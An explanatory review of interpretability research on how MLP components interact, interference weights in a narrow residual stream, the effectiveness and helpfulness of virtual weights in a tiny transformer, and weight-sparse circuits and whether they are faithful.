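Splitting an MLP's matrices into components doesn't explain the nonlinear function between them. Each neuron adds up contributions from many components before applying that function, so one component's effect can depend on all the others. The circuits above summarise these interactions with gradients, which measure how strongly one component influences another on a given prompt but don't reveal the rule that connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how often pairs of components contribute strongly to the same neurons. Most strong overlaps were within groups of related components or involved a few components that interacted with almost all the others. They call this evidence preliminary.

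Another approach is to use an MLP with a simpler nonlinearity. A bilinear MLP applies two matrices to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry. If the rows of the two matrices are wᵢ and vᵢ, the output along a direction u is

Σ uᵢ(wᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x) = xᵀQx,

where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights and u. Its eigenvectors qⱼ are perpendicular, and with eigenvalues λⱼ the output becomes

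λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue raises the output when the input points along it in either direction, and one with a negative eigenvalue lowers it. Suppose the output is x₁x₂. Then Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), with eigenvalues ½ and −½ and eigenvectors along (1,1) and (1,−1). The formula gives ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which equals x₁x₂. A researcher can therefore read the nonlinear step from the weights too.

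Pearce and colleagues reported in 2024 that these matrices had interpretable low-rank structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. When only a few eigenvalues are large, a few eigenvectors describe most of what raises or lowers an output. The method works only for models built with bilinear layers, and it describes one output direction at a time, which the researcher has to choose. The eigenvectors are also perpendicular, so, like singular vectors, they can't all line up with packed features, which are not perpendicular.

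### Do the components come out the same twice?

If a network has one true set of mechanisms, decomposing it again from a different random start should give the same components. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five seeds, matched each component in one run with the most similar one in another, and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | Trained | Before training |
|---|---|---|
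| Read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one components | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Groups of components | 0.32 | Not reported |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | Not reported |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | Not reported |

The components are much more similar than chance would explain, but most don't match. Cosine similarity looks especially low for whole components, partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosine between their read directions and the cosine between their write directions. Standard transcoders are far more consistent than VPD, but transcoders trained on the final output are no more consistent than VPD. The training objective therefore seems to matter as much as the choice between decomposing weights and activations.

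One possible cause is that rank one is too small a unit for some mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional quantity and always uses both dimensions. Its matrix could be the identity on a plane, which can be split into two rank-one components along any pair of perpendicular directions. Two runs could therefore produce different components that add up to the same mechanism. Rank-one components also make the third requirement stricter than it needs to be, because the masks can remove one of the mechanism's components and keep the other.

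To recover larger mechanisms, Bushnaq and colleagues group components that are often important on the same tokens, including components from different matrices. The groups match only slightly better than single components do (0.32 compared with 0.28). They should match much better if arbitrary choices within larger mechanisms caused most of the disagreement. However, the researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, and it misses mechanisms whose parts act at different tokens, as the query and key components of an attention pattern often do.

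They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case agreement between seeds would be the wrong test. If so, a single component is harder to interpret, because a label such as "female" may describe one workable way of dividing the weights, and another run might divide the same computation differently. Some components also mix properties. In the princess circuit, the component that carries femaleness out of the first MLP also responds to a range of other contexts, perhaps mostly scientific ones.

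## Connections forced through a narrow residual stream: a one-layer transformer

The connections between a network's features could be hard to read even if a decomposition found every feature, mixed none of them together, and gave the same result on every run. Features in different parts of a network affect each other through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the connections also have to share those dimensions.

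The simplest example is the direct path from a model's input tokens to its predictions. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a table of each input token's effect on each output token's logit has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million. Each entry is a virtual weight between two ordinary tokens, so there are no features to interpret.

But each entry is also the dot product of an embedding vector and an unembedding vector. If the residual stream is 256 numbers wide, these vectors hold only 2 × 4,096 × 256 numbers, or about 2.1 million, and the table has rank at most 256. Training can't set the entries independently, because changing one number in a token's embedding can change all 4,096 entries in its row.

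Suppose a model with a residual stream of width one has to learn that "York" follows "New", "Angeles" follows "Los", and "Francisco" follows "San". It can handle the first two pairs by giving "New" and "York" the number 1 and "Los" and "Angeles" the number −1. The third pair has to share a sign with one of the others, so in this example "San" and "Francisco" also get 1. Multiplying each first word's number by each second word's number gives this table.

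| Input | "York" | "Angeles" | "Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| "Los" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| "San" | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The negative entries are harmless because they lower the scores of wrong continuations. But "San" now raises the score of "York" as much as that of "Francisco". The connection from "San" to "York" is an interference weight, and nothing in the table distinguishes it from the useful weights.

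A wider stream makes the overlaps smaller. Two random unit vectors in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/16. But with 4,096 output tokens, the largest cosine between a given input vector and any of the output vectors would be about 0.22 by chance. Training can arrange the vectors so that they overlap less than random ones, but no more than 256 of them can be mutually perpendicular.

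### How connections overlap

Early work on superposition used toy models to study how features share dimensions. In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Chris Olah pointed out that the weights between such features must overlap as well. Let xₖ be the direction of feature k in one layer and yₗ the direction of feature l in the next, and suppose that k should ideally affect l with strength w*ₖₗ. A matrix that includes all these connections is roughly

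W ≈ Σ w*ₖₗ yₗxₖᵀ.

To find the connection from feature i to feature j, a researcher calculates

yⱼᵀWxᵢ ≈ Σ w*ₖₗ (yⱼ·yₗ)(xₖ·xᵢ).

One term in this sum is the ideal weight from i to j. Every other term is the weight of a different connection, scaled by two cosines. With random directions in 256 dimensions, a connection that shares neither feature contributes only about 1/256 of its strength.

But many such leaks add up. If 4,096 features each have one connection of strength 1, each to a different target feature, the leaks create connections between unrelated features with a typical strength of about 0.27. With nearly 16.8 million unrelated pairs, the strongest accidental connections would be stronger than most of the real ones.

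The sum may also be too simple a description. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and the network has to double both. The formula adds a weight of 2 for each feature and gets 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, use a case like this to question whether the weights in a narrow network are sums of ideal weights. Parameter decomposition relies on the same assumption.

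Olah and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce 100 features after squeezing them into 20 dimensions. Each feature only had to affect itself, so 100 virtual weights were useful and the other 9,900 were interference. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex toy network, the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated the two kinds.

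Interference weights have two competing definitions. Under one, interference is the difference between a virtual weight's actual value and the value it would have if training could set it freely. The other is based on how removing the weight affects the loss. If a connection should have strength 1 but the narrow stream reduces it to 0.7, the interference is −0.3 under the first definition. Under the second, the connection is useful if removing it makes the predictions worse.

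Both take a lot of compute, because the first requires training a separate weight for every pair of features and the second requires testing every pair. A model with 10 million features has 100 trillion pairs.

Interference weights still affect what a model does. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think researchers can probably ignore interference when checking a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced. They describe all of this work as preliminary.

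### Expanding a tiny language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss-based definition to a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread. The model has about 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its single layer has four attention heads of width 64 and an MLP with 1,024 neurons, and its residual stream has a width of 256. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code.

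The model has no normalisation or bias terms, so each path through it multiplies the same matrices on every input. It makes predictions by adding the contributions of a direct path, attention and the MLP. For example, it correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", even though the direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

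The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then calculated every virtual weight between the model's inputs, the transcoder's features and the output tokens. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 possible positions in the text. These virtual weights fall into six families.

| Family | What each weight connects | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | An input token or position to an output token | 21.0 |
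| Tokens to features | An input token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 |
| Features to logits | A transcoder feature to an output token | 16.8 |
| Query-key | An attending token or position to one it might attend to, for each head | 104.9 |
| Attention to logits | An attended token or position to an output token, for each head | 83.9 |
| Attention to features | An attended token or position to a transcoder feature, for each head | 83.9 |

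These weights total about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. Most belong to the attention heads, where the restriction is tightest. Each head's table has thousands of rows and columns but a rank of at most 64.

The expanded model gives the same predictions as the original only because the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in. They don't explain or score those errors.

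### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson measure each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

Let a be the list of amounts that a weight adds to each logit on a given token, and let p be the model's predicted probabilities. Effectiveness is

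½ E[Varₚ(a)],

where Varₚ(a) is the variance of a when each output token counts in proportion to its probability, and E averages over the training text. This approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. Using the variance leaves out any amount added equally to every logit, which softmax cancels.

For a weight w that affects only output token j, the formula becomes

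½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the activity of the source. For an input token, s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose one weight from a token has strength 2 and raises a continuation with a probability of 0.1%. Another has strength 0.5 and raises a continuation with a probability of 30%. The weaker weight is about 13 times as effective, because its target is a plausible continuation.

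The helpfulness of the same kind of weight is the average of

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))),

plus sw on the occasions when j is the correct next token. For the weight of strength 2, removal lowers the loss by about 0.0009 whenever a different token comes next. If the target does come next, removal raises the loss by almost exactly 2. The weight therefore helps overall if its target follows more than about once in 2,300 occurrences of the source.

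Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so measuring their average helpfulness takes a lot of text. The researchers calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights from about 537 million tokens, but they estimated helpfulness only for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

### Which large weights are useful?

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers argue that the weight wouldn't be large if training could set it directly. Their case is convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so the large weight can't be the result of a badly chosen feature.

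The harm is small because other paths lower the score of "utions". The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The top two continuations by effectiveness are "T" and then "E", and the other leading ones are also upper-case and plausible.

Large virtual weights aren't always misleading. For example, one transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness changes little.

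Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights make tokens in Arabic script more likely. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain mixed in with helpful ones, because a weight can affect the predictions and still make them worse.

A third feature shows how reading only the largest weights can give the wrong explanation. It is strongly active only on line breaks, particularly in blocks of code that declare one item after another. Position alone never activates it, although its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text and suggest that it responds to where a token is. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Their sum is never more than about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

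The most effective inputs include negative weights from whitespace tokens other than line breaks. Attention to nearby code provides enough input to activate the feature on both line breaks and other whitespace, but the negative weights keep it inactive on the other whitespace. To work this out, the researchers had to combine weights from several families and check the model's activations.

The researchers then looked for a general pattern in a sample of 1,111 weights that covered the full range of effectiveness. The most effective weights in every family were helpful, and the top ones were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Effectiveness declined smoothly over many orders of magnitude, with no natural cutoff.

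### How many weights the model can lose

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a short list of connections that a person could read. Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms.

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
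|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

The full model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing evenly among all tokens. An increase of 0.07 is about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more.

So most virtual weights are unnecessary for good predictions, but the 50 million left after removing 85% are still about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Removing 99% left about as many weights as the original model has, but made the predictions much worse.

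A sample of 7,765 weights suggests why it is hard to remove more weights. On average, 47.6% of the sample helped and about 13% had no effect. Many of the helpful weights had effects too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly helpful ones still made up tens of percent of the sample. The total harm was about one-thirteenth of the total help.

Relatively few weights provided most of the help. Keeping 90% of it would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, while keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates are uncertain because 2.4% of the sample is fewer than 200 weights. They also assume that the effects of removing many weights add up, which may not be true.

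### Why a better filter may not be enough

The researchers think the main obstacle is their choice of basis (the tokens, positions and features between which they measured connections) rather than their method of filtering. Helpfulness measures a weight's value directly, and so many weights are helpful that any filter strict enough to leave a short list would discard some of them.

A perfect ranking would improve little on filtering by effectiveness unless researchers were willing to accept much worse predictions. Keeping only the most helpful 2.4% of weights would leave a much shorter list but give up 10% of the help. If the loss rose in proportion, it would increase by about 0.5 nats, seven times as much as it did when the researchers removed the least effective 85%. By the same rough calculation, keeping the most helpful 13.6% would increase the loss by about 0.05 nats. Filtering by effectiveness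 already does nearly as well, keeping 15% of the weights and increasing the loss by 0.07 nats.

A different basis could shorten the list without discarding anything useful. Suppose 500 tokens end words, 2,000 tokens begin them, and the model has learned that a new word usually follows the end of another. In a table of tokens, this rule takes up 500 × 2,000, or a million, entries, all of which may be useful. With one feature for "a word has just ended", the rule needs only 500 connections into the feature and 2,000 out of it. The million entries form a rank-one block, which is easy to describe once someone has found the right feature. The researchers give a similar example but haven't found such a basis for their model.

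They also acknowledge that some of their transcoder's features mix several properties, and that the four attention heads probably do too. Better features might reduce the number of helpful weights, but nobody knows by how much.

These numbers come from one tiny model whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Larger models have wider residual streams but probably represent many more features, so the share of interference could be higher or lower. Training the same model again would be a useful check. If the pattern from the toy networks holds, the connection from "IN" to "utions" should be weak or absent in most copies, while the one from "IN" to "E" should appear in nearly all of them.

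### Weighting by co-activation

Measuring helpfulness for every connection would be impractical in a large model. A method that needs less computation multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This removes many accidental connections. For example, a large weight between a feature for French text and one for computer code gets a score near zero if the two features are never active together. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

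This method misses inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a score of zero. The line-break feature depends on inhibitory connections. For inputs to features, Turner, Wu and Batson instead measure effectiveness by removing each weight and recalculating whether the feature is active. This captures inhibition but takes more computation.

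They report that effectiveness and co-activation scores are otherwise quite similar. Co-activation may therefore be a reasonable substitute in larger models, but it would leave the same problem of too many useful weights.

### Training with sparse weights

Another approach is to prevent most of the overlap during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every step. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

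Each unit in such a model reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. If one unit writes to coordinates 4 and 90 and another reads coordinates 12 and 300, the virtual weight between them is exactly zero. A sparse model can also have a wider stream without more nonzero weights, so there is less need for features to share coordinates.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that still performed well when they fixed all the others at their average activity. One model needed only 12 units and 9 connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

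A circuit for counting nested brackets passed a harder test. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability. This is much stronger evidence than a readable diagram, because the researchers used their explanation to correctly predict a failure that had played no part in finding the circuit.

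Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Editing a sparse unit that tracks the type of quotation mark changed the dense model's answer as expected, but a similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

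*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) also raises doubts about whether the small circuits show how the sparse models work. Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori then searched for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a sentence about a man and "when" a sentence about a woman. The search found one with about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for the corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 units.

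The search can therefore build a circuit for something the model was never trained to do. Drori also found units that had one role in a circuit and a different one in the full model. One unit responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model.

Another test used sentences with two names, where the final pronoun had to match the gender of the first. All the sentences in the search paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed the search's accuracy threshold failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

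These results are a problem for the search method, but Drori says they don't count against sparse training. Drori set removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. Drori thinks using averages might make the circuits more faithful, but it would also make them larger, with about 100 units for the pronoun task. It is unclear how much smaller sparse models' circuits would be if the search also had to preserve each unit's role.

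### Looking for a better basis

Researchers can also look for sparser connections without changing the original model, for example by limiting how many earlier features each transcoder feature can depend on during training. This targets interference directly, but the resulting network may not compute things the same way as the original.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem for transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. In a toy network that computes logical functions, the correct circuit has several steps, but the transcoder can replace it with a sum of one-step connections. For example, if A activates B and B activates C, the transcoder might connect A directly to C. Its output would be right, but a researcher reading its weights would not learn that B was involved.

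Parameter decomposition stays closer to the original weights, but it doesn't remove interference. Its components also read from and write to the residual stream, so two unrelated components can have a large virtual weight between them if their directions overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson expect such decompositions to have similar interference.

They suggest using effectiveness and helpfulness to recognise a better basis. In a good basis, researchers could discard nearly all the weights as ineffective or harmful and keep a few helpful ones. A transcoder that skipped steps might also do well on this test, so researchers would still have to change the intermediate features and check that the original model responds as the connections predict.
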